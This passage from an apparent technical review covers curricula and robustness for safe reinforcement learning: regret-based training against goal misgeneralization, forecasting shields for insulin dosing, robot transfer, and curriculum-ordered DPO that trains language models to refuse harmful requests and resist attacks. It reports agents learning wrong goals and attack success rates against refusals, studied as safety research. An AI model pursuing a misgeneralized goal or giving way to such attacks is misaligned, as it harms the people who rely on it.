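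In Pong, the plain curriculum lost every point at 25/255 and BCL won every point, but that comparison is less fair because the plain curriculum started from an ordinary policy, while BCL started from one that could already withstand weak attacks. At the strongest attacks in Freeway and RoadRunner, one plain curriculum did about as well as some versions of BCL. Repeated runs also take more training, and Wu and Vorobeychik equalised the training per run rather than in total.

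A policy can also look robust only because a particular attack doesn't work on it. Most attacks use the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the agent's choice. One of the Pong policies had gradients close to zero almost everywhere, which gave these attacks little information to use. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore ran four attacks on every policy and reported the lowest reward.

BCL's tests used stronger attack methods than its training did, but in BankHeist and RoadRunner the last stage of the curriculum already aimed at the largest pixel changes in the test. BCL's results are therefore weaker evidence of robustness to shift than those of DR-SPCRL, whose tests used new disturbances. DR-SPCRL, which came three years later, replaces BCL's repeated trials with a single run, during which the program can estimate how much reward it loses by becoming more robust. Both methods measure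 only reward.

### Searching for contexts that reveal the wrong goal

To build a curriculum of increasingly strong disturbances, the designer must know what kind of disturbance to expect. Regret-based environment design instead trains the current policy on contexts it handles badly, chosen for their high expected regret. In theory, minimising the worst-case regret protects against goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well practical methods provide this protection in three grid worlds where a mouse can learn the wrong goal.

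| Grid world | Usual training contexts | Revealing contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The cheese is in the top-left corner | The cheese is elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | The cheese is on the dish | The cheese and the dish are apart |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In the last of these, the mouse has to collect keys and use them to open chests. A mouse that collects every key it can does well when keys are scarce, but wastes time on keys it can't use when chests are scarce.

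They varied the share of revealing contexts in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as reference points, and then tested every policy on revealing contexts only. The comparison method was domain randomisation, which draws training contexts from a fixed distribution. The two regret-based methods work as follows:

- **Robust prioritised level replay** keeps a store of contexts. In some rounds, it draws new contexts, estimates the mouse's regret in each and stores those with the highest regret, without training on the new ones. In other rounds, it trains the mouse on stored contexts and updates their estimates.
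- **ACCEL** does the same but also makes small random edits to stored contexts, such as moving a wall, and keeps the results if their regret is high.

To teach the right goal, domain randomisation needed about 10% of training contexts to be revealing in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. With fewer, the mouse remained skilful but pursued the wrong goal. The regret-based methods all succeeded at 1% in the corner world. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, was robust in all three worlds even when only one training context in 100,000 was revealing. Once a revealing maze enters the store, ACCEL keeps it there and generates similar mazes from it until the mouse learns to solve it.

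The exact values came from a graph algorithm that solves each maze, but most real tasks can't be solved this way. With estimated regret, every method failed when the share of revealing contexts fell below some threshold. Level replay with estimated regret was the least robust combination, partly because it can only store contexts it has already drawn.

The type of edit also matters. In the main experiments, edits never turned an ordinary context into a revealing one, so at a share of 0% ACCEL had no revealing contexts to find. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even at 0%. To get this protection, a designer has to let the program change the relevant feature, which requires some idea of what might go wrong.

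### Poor estimates of regret

ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation in the key world. It estimated regret as the highest return the mouse had ever achieved in a context, minus its current average return there. This works if the mouse sometimes does well by luck, but it rarely did with only three chests in the maze.

For example, if each opened chest earns one point, the mouse may average 1 point in a revealing maze where 3 are possible. If it has never opened more than one chest there, the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2. In an ordinary maze it may average 2 points and have reached 3 once, for an estimated regret of 1, so the program trains on the ordinary maze. ACCEL's edits made this worse, apparently because they gave it more freedom to follow the wrong estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second policy to estimate the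 best possible return, or using the predictions of the agent's own value network.

The problem also occurs outside grid worlds. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates in a simulation where a wheeled robot navigates by laser range readings. They sorted 2,500 contexts by how often the robot succeeded and compared the estimates with these success rates. One estimate rose slightly with the success rate, and the other was so noisy that it gave high scores to many contexts the robot had already mastered. Much of the training therefore went into contexts where the robot had little left to learn. The researchers suspect that the estimates are poor because the robot, which sees only part of its surroundings, can't predict its own returns well enough.

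Sampling for Learnability scores each context as p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in that context, instead of estimating regret. A success rate of 50% gives a score of 0.25, a rate of 90% gives 0.09, and rates of 0% and 100% both give zero. With the default settings, the method tests the current policy on 5,000 random contexts and stores the 1,000 with the highest scores. It then trains the policy for 50 updates, with half the contexts drawn from the stored set and half newly generated at random, before repeating the search. The method outperformed domain randomisation, level replay and ACCEL in four environments.

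Rutherford and colleagues also proposed a stricter test. They draw 10,000 solvable contexts, find the small percentage in which a policy succeeds least often, and run the policy again on those. The second run is needed because a policy may do badly in some contexts the first time by chance. The contexts come from the training generator, so the test is in-distribution, but it can expose failures that don't show up in an average. The test measures success, but researchers could apply the same procedure to cost, which would be more informative about safety than an average over all contexts.

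This remedy probably wouldn't help against goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always runs to the corner almost never gets the cheese in a revealing maze, so the maze scores close to zero and stays out of the store, even though exact regret would rank it near the top. The random half of the training contexts would still include a few revealing mazes, but no more often than domain randomisation does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that no one had studied such methods for this problem.

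### Regret that training cannot remove

A curriculum that selects tasks by regret can choose poorly when some of the context is hidden from the agent, even if regret is computed exactly. In the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, the agent can only guess which arm holds the goal. Regret stays high no matter what the agent learns, so the curriculum keeps choosing these mazes and learning stalls.

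Learnability scores have the same weakness. An agent that guesses at random in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible score, 0.25. Beukman and colleagues address the stall directly by fixing the agent's behaviour in those mazes and then minimising regret in the rest.

The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the problem because the mouse sees the whole maze, but safety tasks with hidden conditions may not avoid it. In simulated diabetes care, if the policy can't determine a patient's insulin sensitivity in time, that patient might produce high regret under any policy. A regret-based curriculum could then devote most of its training to such patients.

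### Which changes to practise

A simpler approach is to vary one feature of the environment during training and then test whether the agent can cope when all the features vary. Panayiotou and Simsek (2024), in *Curricula for Learning Robust Policies with Factored State Representations in Changing Environments*, tried this on a version of the frozen lake environment where the grid size, holes, start and goal can all change between episodes. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling into a hole and loses 0.1 for each move.

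One agent received the whole grid as an image. The other received a factored representation, which splits the state into separate variables such as the agent's location and each square's distance from the goal. The final version of this second agent received only the distances for the squares next to it. This made the task much easier, because an agent can solve it by always moving to the neighbouring square with the smallest distance.

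The image-based agent usually moved back and forth without reaching the goal, whichever curriculum it had followed. The curriculum made a large difference for the factored agent. After training on a single lake, it solved only about a quarter of new lakes and got stuck in most of the others. It learned to cope with random lakes when training varied only the holes or only the goal, but not when training varied only the size or only the start.

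Panayiotou and Simsek had first measured how much regret each change caused in an agent trained on one lake. Changing the size caused little regret, while changing any of the other three caused a lot. These measurements correctly indicated that varying the size would not be useful, but wrongly suggested that varying the start would be.

They measured reward and regret without a cost limit, but they also counted falls, which makes this one of the few such studies that measure harm directly. The figures below cover 50 epochs of 900 steps on random lakes, after performance had settled.

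| What varied in training | Moves, as a multiple of the optimal agent's | Falls per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.6 | 24.8 |
| Choice among 15 stored lakes | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Only the holes | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Only the goal | 8.8 | 5.4 |

The agent that had practised on fully random lakes had the lowest regret and by far the most falls. This is partly because a faster agent fits more episodes into an epoch and so has more chances to fall. But the random-lake agent fell 4.6 times as often as the slowest agent, and if the move counts are per episode, it played only about 2.4 times as many episodes.

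This is the same problem as with the self-driving car that is penalized for each collision. Each quick success earns another 10 points, which can make up for a fall. Anyone who ranked these curricula by regret alone would therefore have recommended the one with the most accidents. The random-lake agent also had an advantage, since it was the only one trained under the test conditions.

### Practice at the edge of the safe region

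Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, choose training scenarios by safety rather than regret. They estimate where a trained policy behaves safely, and then give it more practice in situations where the estimate is uncertain. The method has two phases of training:

1. The agent learns a policy with ordinary PPO. Meanwhile, a second network learns to compress each image the agent sees into a short list of numbers, so that similar situations have similar numbers.
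2. The program records 1,000 episodes and labels each one safe or unsafe. Labelling whole episodes allows for rules such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed, which no single state can break.
3. From these labels, it draws two boundaries in the compressed space. The inner boundary is a cautious estimate of the safe region, and the outer one is a generous estimate.
4. It finds situations between the two boundaries, looks up the starting states that led to them, and continues training from those starting states.

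The program also calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an episode violates the safety rules. The theorem behind the bounds turns a count of violations into a statement about their true probability. If k of N episodes break the rules and the boundary has n adjustable numbers, then, except with probability δ, the true probability is at most

[ k + n − 1 + √(2(k + n − 1) ln(1/δ)) ] / N

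If 50 of 1,000 episodes are unsafe, n is 33 and δ is 0.001 (the value used in the experiments), the formula gives (82 + 33.7)/1,000, or 11.6%. This is more than twice the observed 5% because the boundary was fitted to the same limited sample.

In Ant, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, the bounds after the first phase were 11% and 41%. The second phase lowered them to 9% and 18%. The same amount of further PPO training gave 20% and 45%. The closest competitor, a curriculum of adversarial disturbances, reached 9% and 24% and earned slightly more reward. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the upper bound fell from 48% to 15%.

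A narrow gap between the bounds means that the violation probability is known more precisely, but the probability can still be high. An upper bound of 18% allows almost one unsafe episode in five. The method uses the safety labels to choose scenarios, and PPO then trains the agent to maximise reward in them, not to meet a cost limit.

The guarantee is in-distribution because Prashant and Easwaran assume that the episodes they sample are representative of those after deployment, although their stated motivation includes changed transitions and unfamiliar states. If the distribution of whole episodes shifts by a total variation distance of 0.1, the upper bound for Ant rises from 18% to 28%. Even a small physical change may cause a much larger shift. A slightly more slippery floor affects every step, and over hundreds of steps the resulting episodes can become almost entirely different from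 those in the sample.

### Noise and a cost limit without a curriculum

*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains for changed conditions under an explicit constraint on cost. Wan, Yang and colleagues add it to existing safe algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian. Training uses all its noise levels from the beginning, so it isn't a curriculum, but it is a useful comparison.

For each state, the program makes five noisy copies at each of ten noise strengths from 0.1 to 1. It predicts future reward and cost from every copy and combines the predictions into one value for reward and one for cost. The Lagrangian method then uses these values as usual. In theory, the combination is pessimistic, giving extra weight to low rewards and high costs. Wan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to solving a robust CMDP, so the method doesn't need a separate search for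 the worst dynamics.

The paper's implementation may be less pessimistic than its theory. A network assigns a weight to each noise strength, and its output function makes the weights add up to 1. The equation meant to determine how the strengths reinforce one another then has only one solution, zero reinforcement. The result is close to an ordinary weighted average, so the benefit may come from averaging over noise rather than from guarding against the worst case.

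The experiments tested *Fuz-RL* on four tasks in which a controller balances or moves either a pole on a cart or a small drone. The tests added noise to the observations, sudden disturbances to the actions, or changes to physical properties such as the drone's mass. With three base algorithms, there were 36 comparisons. Adding *Fuz-RL* lowered the share of constraint violations in 29 of them, left it unchanged in five and raised it in two. Return usually rose as well.

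Violations often remained frequent. When the drone had to follow a path under altered physics, *Fuz-RL* reduced PPO-Lagrangian's violation share from 0.58 to 0.38. CUP, another base algorithm, had a share of only 0.12 without *Fuz-RL*, and *Fuz-RL* did not improve on it. In this task, the choice of safe algorithm mattered more than the added training for noise. Against RAMU, an earlier method that also combines robustness with safety constraints, *Fuz-RL* had higher returns in 83% of comparisons but fewer violations in only 53%.

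Wan and colleagues also ran experiments on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The agents trained with disturbances of strength 0.5, and the observation noise in the tests never exceeded that level. The results therefore show only that the agents could handle noise no stronger than the disturbances they had trained with.

The number of noise levels involved a trade-off similar to that of a fixed robustness budget. Violations were frequent with one level, while training became harder and reward fell with 25. Using 5 to 15 levels worked best. Starting with the weakest noise and adding stronger levels as the agent learned to meet its cost limit might make it practical to use more levels. Comparing this schedule with *Fuz-RL*'s fixed set, on noise stronger than any in training, would directly test whether a curriculum makes a constrained agent safer after a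 shift.

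## Tests of safe policies on people and settings not seen in training

Kwon and colleagues used their diabetes simulations to measure how much less safe constrained policies become when applied to new patients. None of the policies was trained with a curriculum, so the results show how much loss of safety a curriculum would have to prevent.

### One patient in training, nine in the test

The simulator calculates how a virtual patient's glucose responds to food, insulin and exercise. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend an insulin dose, a meal, both or neither. It receives 14 numbers, including the glucose sensor's reading, the recent trend and the amount of insulin still active in the body, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity. The simulator also rejects some dangerous recommendations, including any insulin dose when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, so the patient has some protection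 under every policy.

Kwon and colleagues studied children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 diabetes without a pump. In each of the nine groups, they trained eight algorithms on one patient, with a cost limit of 100, and tested the policies on nine other patients without further training. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven.

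The results use two clinical measures. Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is the average over time of a penalty, 10 × f(G)², where G is the glucose level and

f(G) = 1.509 × [ (ln G)^1.084 − 5.381 ]

The penalty is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises faster below that level than above it. Readings of 50 and 250 both get a penalty of about 22, although 50 is only 20 below the range and 250 is 70 above it.

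| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
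| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On the training patients, seven algorithms met both targets, a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5, but they missed both on new patients. Their time in range fell by an average of 10.4 percentage points (range 8.4 to 12.7), or about two and a half hours a day. The algorithms that did best in training tended to lose the most, so the spread among the seven shrank from 6.6 points to 3.6. Choosing the algorithm with the best training results would have gained little on new patients.

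Among new patients with type 1 diabetes, CPO had a rate of 12.4% for low-glucose events, which are more dangerous, and 0.3% for high-glucose events.

PCPO, which projects each policy update back towards the constraint, showed no drop in time in range after the shift, but it kept even the training patients in range only 37% of the time. A small drop can mean that the policy was already bad, so researchers testing robustness have to report the level of safety after the shift as well as the change.

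### How much of the gap comes from the shift

During training, the constraint applied to a cost that tracked the risk index, not to the two clinical targets. The results therefore show that care became less safe, but they do not directly show whether the expected cost exceeded 100.

Training on only one patient also makes the test severe. The training and test patients don't overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1, and the bound on expected cost allows any change up to the full range of costs. Kwon and colleagues chose this design because data on individual patients are scarce in practice. A developer with a simulator could train on many virtual patients instead.

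A new child would be an in-distribution test for a policy trained on a broad sample of children, and the gap might be much smaller. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction in its tests. It treats new target speeds from the training range as in-distribution, but treats hazards and goals moved away from their usual place near the centre as out-of-distribution.

The longer test episodes probably matter less. Errors can build up over seven days, but an appendix mentions seven-day episodes for the training patients too. If the main comparison used those runs, episode length can't explain the gap.

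The lack of a reference policy for each new patient is a more serious omission. Some of the 10-point loss may arise because certain patients are hard to control under any policy, rather than because they are unfamiliar. A policy trained directly on each new patient would show how much of the loss was avoidable.

The study also didn't test a wider training set or a curriculum, so it can't show whether either would close the gap. The policies' design might limit the benefit of both. Each policy is a small network whose only input is the current 14 numbers, so it has no other record of how the patient responded to earlier doses. Training on many patients might only teach it a compromise dose, too strong for some and too weak for others. A policy with memory could in principle estimate a patient's sensitivity and adjust the dose.

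### Checking each dose with a forecast

Kwon and colleagues leave the trained policy alone and add a shield, a program that checks its recommendations during use. What the shield does depends on the current glucose level:

1. Below 60 mg/dL, it pushes the policy towards 15 grams of rescue carbohydrate and away from insulin, without using a forecast.
2. From 60 up to 80, it makes no forecasts and leaves the choice to the policy. In this zone, small amounts of noise could make a forecasting shield recommend rescue food again and again.
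3. From 80 upwards, it takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size and forecasts glucose for the next two hours. It penalises any combination whose forecast drops below 80 or rises above a threshold set a little under 180.

The penalty lowers an action's probability without ruling it out. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the probability and then rescales, so a penalty of 5 divides the odds of an action by about 148. With that penalty, a dangerous dose that the policy gives a 90% chance drops to about 6% if a safe dose has the other 10%, but a dangerous dose at 99.9% drops only to 87%. A shield of this kind therefore needs a policy that already gives safe alternatives enough probability.

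The forecasting model has learned several patterns of glucose change. For each patient, it finds the mix that best fits recent data, so it can adapt without retraining.

The shield's guarantee depends on a safety margin. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the two hours. Then, if the forecast for an action stays at or above 80 mg/dL, the true level stays at or above 70 mg/dL with at least that probability. The guarantee covers only actions that pass this check, and the policy can still choose one that fails it.

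The assumption about forecast errors is the weak point. The margin of 10 mg/dL is about twice the model's typical error of 4.4, but the theorem concerns the largest overestimate in two hours, which can be much bigger. In a separate comparison of patient groups, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, so a margin of 10 is unlikely to give a useful guarantee for those children. Fitting the mix of patterns to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

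A shift can break guarantees based on forecasts, as Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues show in *When Environments Shift* (2026). They simulated a car that avoids two moving obstacles by staying out of a zone around each one's forecast position. They sized the zones using past forecast errors, aiming to contain the obstacles 90% of the time. When the obstacles headed for new destinations, the zones often failed to contain them, and a car that planned its whole route in advance frequently violated its safety distance. Replanning at every step prevented many of these failures, even when the zones were wrong.

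Rahaman and colleagues restored the guarantee by generating forecast errors to match current conditions, which the car identified from the obstacles' sideways speed. They then enlarged the zones to allow for any remaining mismatch. Safety stayed nearly perfect in all ten shifted environments. This method requires a visible sign of what has changed, but a patient's insulin sensitivity can be inferred only indirectly, from past glucose readings.

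### Where the shield helped and where it failed

The diabetes shield helped most policies, even though its guarantee is uncertain. Among patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14 percentage points to 93%, and CPO's by almost as much to 95%. Based on the reported averages, two of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type met both clinical targets without the shield, and 14 met them with it.

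PCPO stayed below 50% everywhere, as expected when a shield only adjusts the actions a policy proposes. CUP showed no gain among patients with type 1 diabetes.

Results were also mixed for type 2 patients without a pump. Three algorithms increased patients' time in range by between 0.7 and 4.5 points but made their glucose more variable. Kwon and colleagues attribute this variability to rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly. Low-glucose events became rarer with all three algorithms, which fits that explanation. The variability still matters because clinical studies link it to complications independently of time in range.

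A simpler shield with fixed rules shows why forecasting is useful. For example, it blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a correction dose when glucose is very high and little insulin is active. The table shows how this shield affects PPO-Lagrangian in new patients with type 1 diabetes.

| Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
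| None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules prevented slightly more low-glucose events than the forecasts did, but caused many more high ones.

Part of the forecasting shield's advantage may come from its training data. Its model trained on 15 days of simulated glucose readings from each age group, and Kwon and colleagues don't specify which patients the readings came from. If the readings covered more than the single patient used to train the policies, the shield's model trained on a wider variety of patients than the policies did.

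Most of the tests also assumed that patients always follow the advice. When patients accepted only half of the recommendations, the shield increased time in range by 1.9 to 5.0 points. These figures slightly overstate the shield's benefit, because the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that worked best for each algorithm.

Forecasting made most evaluations more than 30 times slower. That may be acceptable for a system that makes a decision every five minutes, but a robot that acts many times a second would need a much faster check.

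### Robots with a different mass and friction

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried instead to make the policy tolerate new dynamics. They trained a robot, called the guide, to move among hazards without a goal while random noise altered its actions. They then varied the robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values, in 64 combinations. The table compares guides trained without noise to guides trained with noise that made up 29% of each action.

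| Task | Cost limit | Worst cost, no noise | Worst cost, 29% noise | Average cost, 29% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 5 | 805 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 863 | 96 | 18 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable objects | 25 | 537 | 859 | 168 |

The noise almost eliminated the cost in the simplest task but raised the worst-case cost in the most crowded one. A guide trained with 12% noise had a worst-case cost of only 90 in the crowded task. But these figures each come from a single batch of guides, so Zubia and colleagues warn against using them to rank noise levels.

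They also tried deliberately harmful disturbances and a bonus for varied actions. In the one-hazard task, at least one guide stayed within its cost limit in all 64 conditions. In the other two tasks, every guide's average cost across the conditions exceeded the limit. Training for disturbances can therefore greatly reduce the harm from a shift but still fail to satisfy the constraint.

Like a robust CMDP, the paper's safety theorem requires a policy that is safe under all dynamics in a large enough set. The theorem doesn't specify how much noise produces such a policy.

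The guide is meant to protect another agent, the student, while the student learns to reach goals under the new dynamics. The student acts until it incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. In a hard test with five hazards, a heavier robot and half the friction, the noise-trained guide kept the student almost free of excess cost from the start. The student also earned more reward early on than a student with an ordinary guide.

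However, a safe guide isn't always a good teacher. One that stands still, for example, teaches the student nothing. The guide with a worst cost of 3 in the simplest task protected its student very poorly under some of the new dynamics.

### More agents and obstacles than in training

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, tested policies in more crowded settings than those used in training. They trained the policies on teams of three simulated robots or drones with three or six obstacles, then tested the policies with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size.

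Their method divides the work between a learned planner and a fixed controller. The planner picks a nearby waypoint for each agent. The controller steers the agent towards it but removes any part of the movement that would bring the agent too close to its neighbours. The required distance grows with the square of the closing speed, because a faster agent needs more room to brake.

The team's safety rate, the share of agents that avoid collisions for a whole episode, stayed close to 100% as the number of agents grew. All the purely learned methods in the comparison failed to stay safe. One used a Lagrangian method, and another subtracted a safety penalty from the reward and gradually increased the penalty's weight during training. Increasing the penalty is a form of staged training, but that method's failure is weak evidence about curricula because the schedule changed only the penalty and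 the agents never practised with larger teams.

Tests under the training conditions suggest that the safety carried over because most of it came from a rule that applies in the same way for any number of agents. With the controller and a simple rule for heading to the goal, but no learned planner, safety rates were already 97% to 99.6%. In one task, the planner raised the share of agents that reached their goals safely from 49% to 87%, but the safety rate only from 97.6% to 99.8%.

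Guo and colleagues prove that the controller prevents collisions under ideal conditions. In practice, fewer than 2% of agents came closer than the safety distance, partly because the controller works in discrete time steps and considers only the nearest neighbours. It also needs a model of how the agents move and brake. This requirement is reasonable for a drone, but no such model is available for a new patient whose insulin sensitivity is unknown.

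### Combining a curriculum, a cost limit and a shift

These tests combine a shift with a cost limit or a safety rule, but they don't use a curriculum over tasks. Tomilin and colleagues used curricula with cost limits but did not include a shift, while the curricula of Satheesh and colleagues included a shift without a cost limit. Prashant and Easwaran chose training scenarios for safety, but they set no cost limit and assumed that conditions stay the same.

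Constrained training can still work after a shift. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, reports that training instruction-following robots with SafeVLA, a method that imposes a cost constraint, reduced their safety costs without reducing task success. These results carried over to unfamiliar disturbances and some real-world pick-up tasks. The survey cautions that the findings apply only to the hazards the researchers tested.

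Another approach is to let the agent adapt during use. In safe in-context reinforcement learning, a network learns from records of many tasks, then adjusts to a new one by reading its own recent history, while its weights stay fixed. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the aim as improving from episode to episode on unseen tasks while staying within a cost budget. This approach would give a policy the memory that the diabetes policies lacked. But in one test task in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns where the obstacles are from the costs it incurs. A medical system that learned this way might have to harm a patient before it could treat that patient safely.

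Researchers could test a curriculum directly in the diabetes simulator by training some policies on several patients in random order and others on the same patients from easiest to hardest, with the same cost limit and amount of training. Testing both groups on patients left out of training would show whether the order matters. Comparing them with policies trained on one patient would show how much of any improvement comes from the variety of patients.

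## Training comparisons: ordering safety data for language models

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained language models to refuse harmful requests, using examples that were either shuffled or ordered from easy to hard. They tested the models on requests that differed from the training data and on deliberate attempts to defeat the refusals. Their main measure of safety was the harmful response rate.

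### Direct preference optimisation

Kumar and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each of their training examples consists of a harmful request x, a safe preferred answer y_w and an unsafe rejected answer y_l.

DPO replaces an older method with two steps. In that method, developers first train a reward model, r(x, y), to predict which answers people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning, usually PPO, to find the language model π that solves

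maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model, π_ref, is normally a copy of the language model from before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

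Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can solve the same problem without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation has three steps:

1. The best policy has a known form, π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). A language model therefore implies a reward for every answer.
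3. In a standard model of preferences, people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels.

The loss for one pair is then

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The expression inside σ is the reward margin. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the loss needs no separate penalty for moving away from the reference model, because the comparison with that model already imposes one.

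At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the safe answer 20 times more likely and the unsafe answer 20 times less likely. With β at 0.1, the margin is then 0.1 × (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.44. A pair's effect on the model is proportional to σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that the model has already learned change it little.

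The effect of training order is easier to study with DPO than with a robot that collects its own data, because the preference pairs are fixed in advance and two runs can use the same data in different orders. The disadvantage is that no new answers are sampled from the model during training, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how well the trained model would generalise to unfamiliar requests.

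### How Staged-Competence orders the pairs

The curriculum that Kumar and colleagues propose, Staged-Competence, works as follows:

1. **Scoring.** Before training, the model answers every request in the data. A small separate network turns this answer, the safe answer and the unsafe answer into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. A pair is easy if the model's own answer is closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one.
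2. **Sorting.** The program divides the pairs into three buckets, from easiest to hardest, and trains on one bucket per stage.
3. **Sampling.** Within a stage, the program draws pairs at random from the easiest part of the bucket, and this part grows until it covers the whole bucket.
4. **Updating the reference.** After each stage, the trained model becomes the reference for the next one.

Suppose the model's answer to one request has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe answer and 0.4 to the unsafe one. The difference is +0.3, so this pair is easy. If the similarities for another request are 0.3 and 0.8, the difference is −0.5, and the pair goes in a later bucket. Because the score depends on the model's own answers, each model gets its own ordering, which stays fixed as the model improves.

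The score is a rough measure because a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request often share a subject and many words, and the embedding network processes only the first 256 tokens. Kumar and colleagues chose this score because it takes little compute, and they didn't test whether a better score would improve the ordering.

The sampling rule comes from research on machine translation. If t is the fraction of the stage completed, the program draws from the easiest fraction c(t) of the bucket, where

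c(t) = √( t × (1 − c₀²) + c₀² )

and c₀, the starting fraction, is 0.01. The program therefore starts with the easiest 1% of the bucket, reaches 50% after a quarter of the stage and 71% after half of it. The square root makes the pool grow quickly at first and more slowly later, when each new pair has to compete with many others for a place in the batch.

### Clean data and models without refusals

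Kumar and colleagues first had to repair the training data. In two widely used collections of preference pairs, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, the answer labeled as preferred is often the wrong one for teaching refusal. In one pair, the rejected answer declines to give out a senator's home address. After a language model checked every answer, only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

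They trained LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, which have 8 to 9 billion parameters, on about 7,400 of these pairs. They started from "abliterated" versions, from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals, so that almost all of the safety would come from the new training. They ran each method with three random seeds and kept β at 0.1. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

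The curriculum made little difference on held-out pairs from the same data. The share of pairs where the model's implied reward was higher for the safe answer rose from 88.9% to 90.0% for LLaMA, from 86.1% to 88.8% for Qwen and from 83.6% to 85.3% for Yi.

The differences were much larger out of distribution. The next table gives the harmful response rate, averaged over three collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI), and the attack success rate, averaged over five kinds of attack.

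| Model | Harmful responses before training | Harmful responses, standard DPO | Harmful responses, Staged-Competence | Attack success, standard DPO | Attack success, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 13.9% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 13.3% | 48.0% | 31.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 8.8% |
| Average | 84.9% | 23.5% | 9.9% | 37.4% | 20.9% |

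Standard DPO had already removed most of the harmful responses, and the curriculum removed more than half of the rest, lowering the rate of harmful responses by 13.6 percentage points and of successful attacks by 16.5. An earlier conference abstract of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* gives 16% and 20% but doesn't mention repeated seeds. The newer figures are more reliable because results varied a lot between runs. For example, Qwen's harmful response rate on AdvBench with standard DPO was 45.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points.

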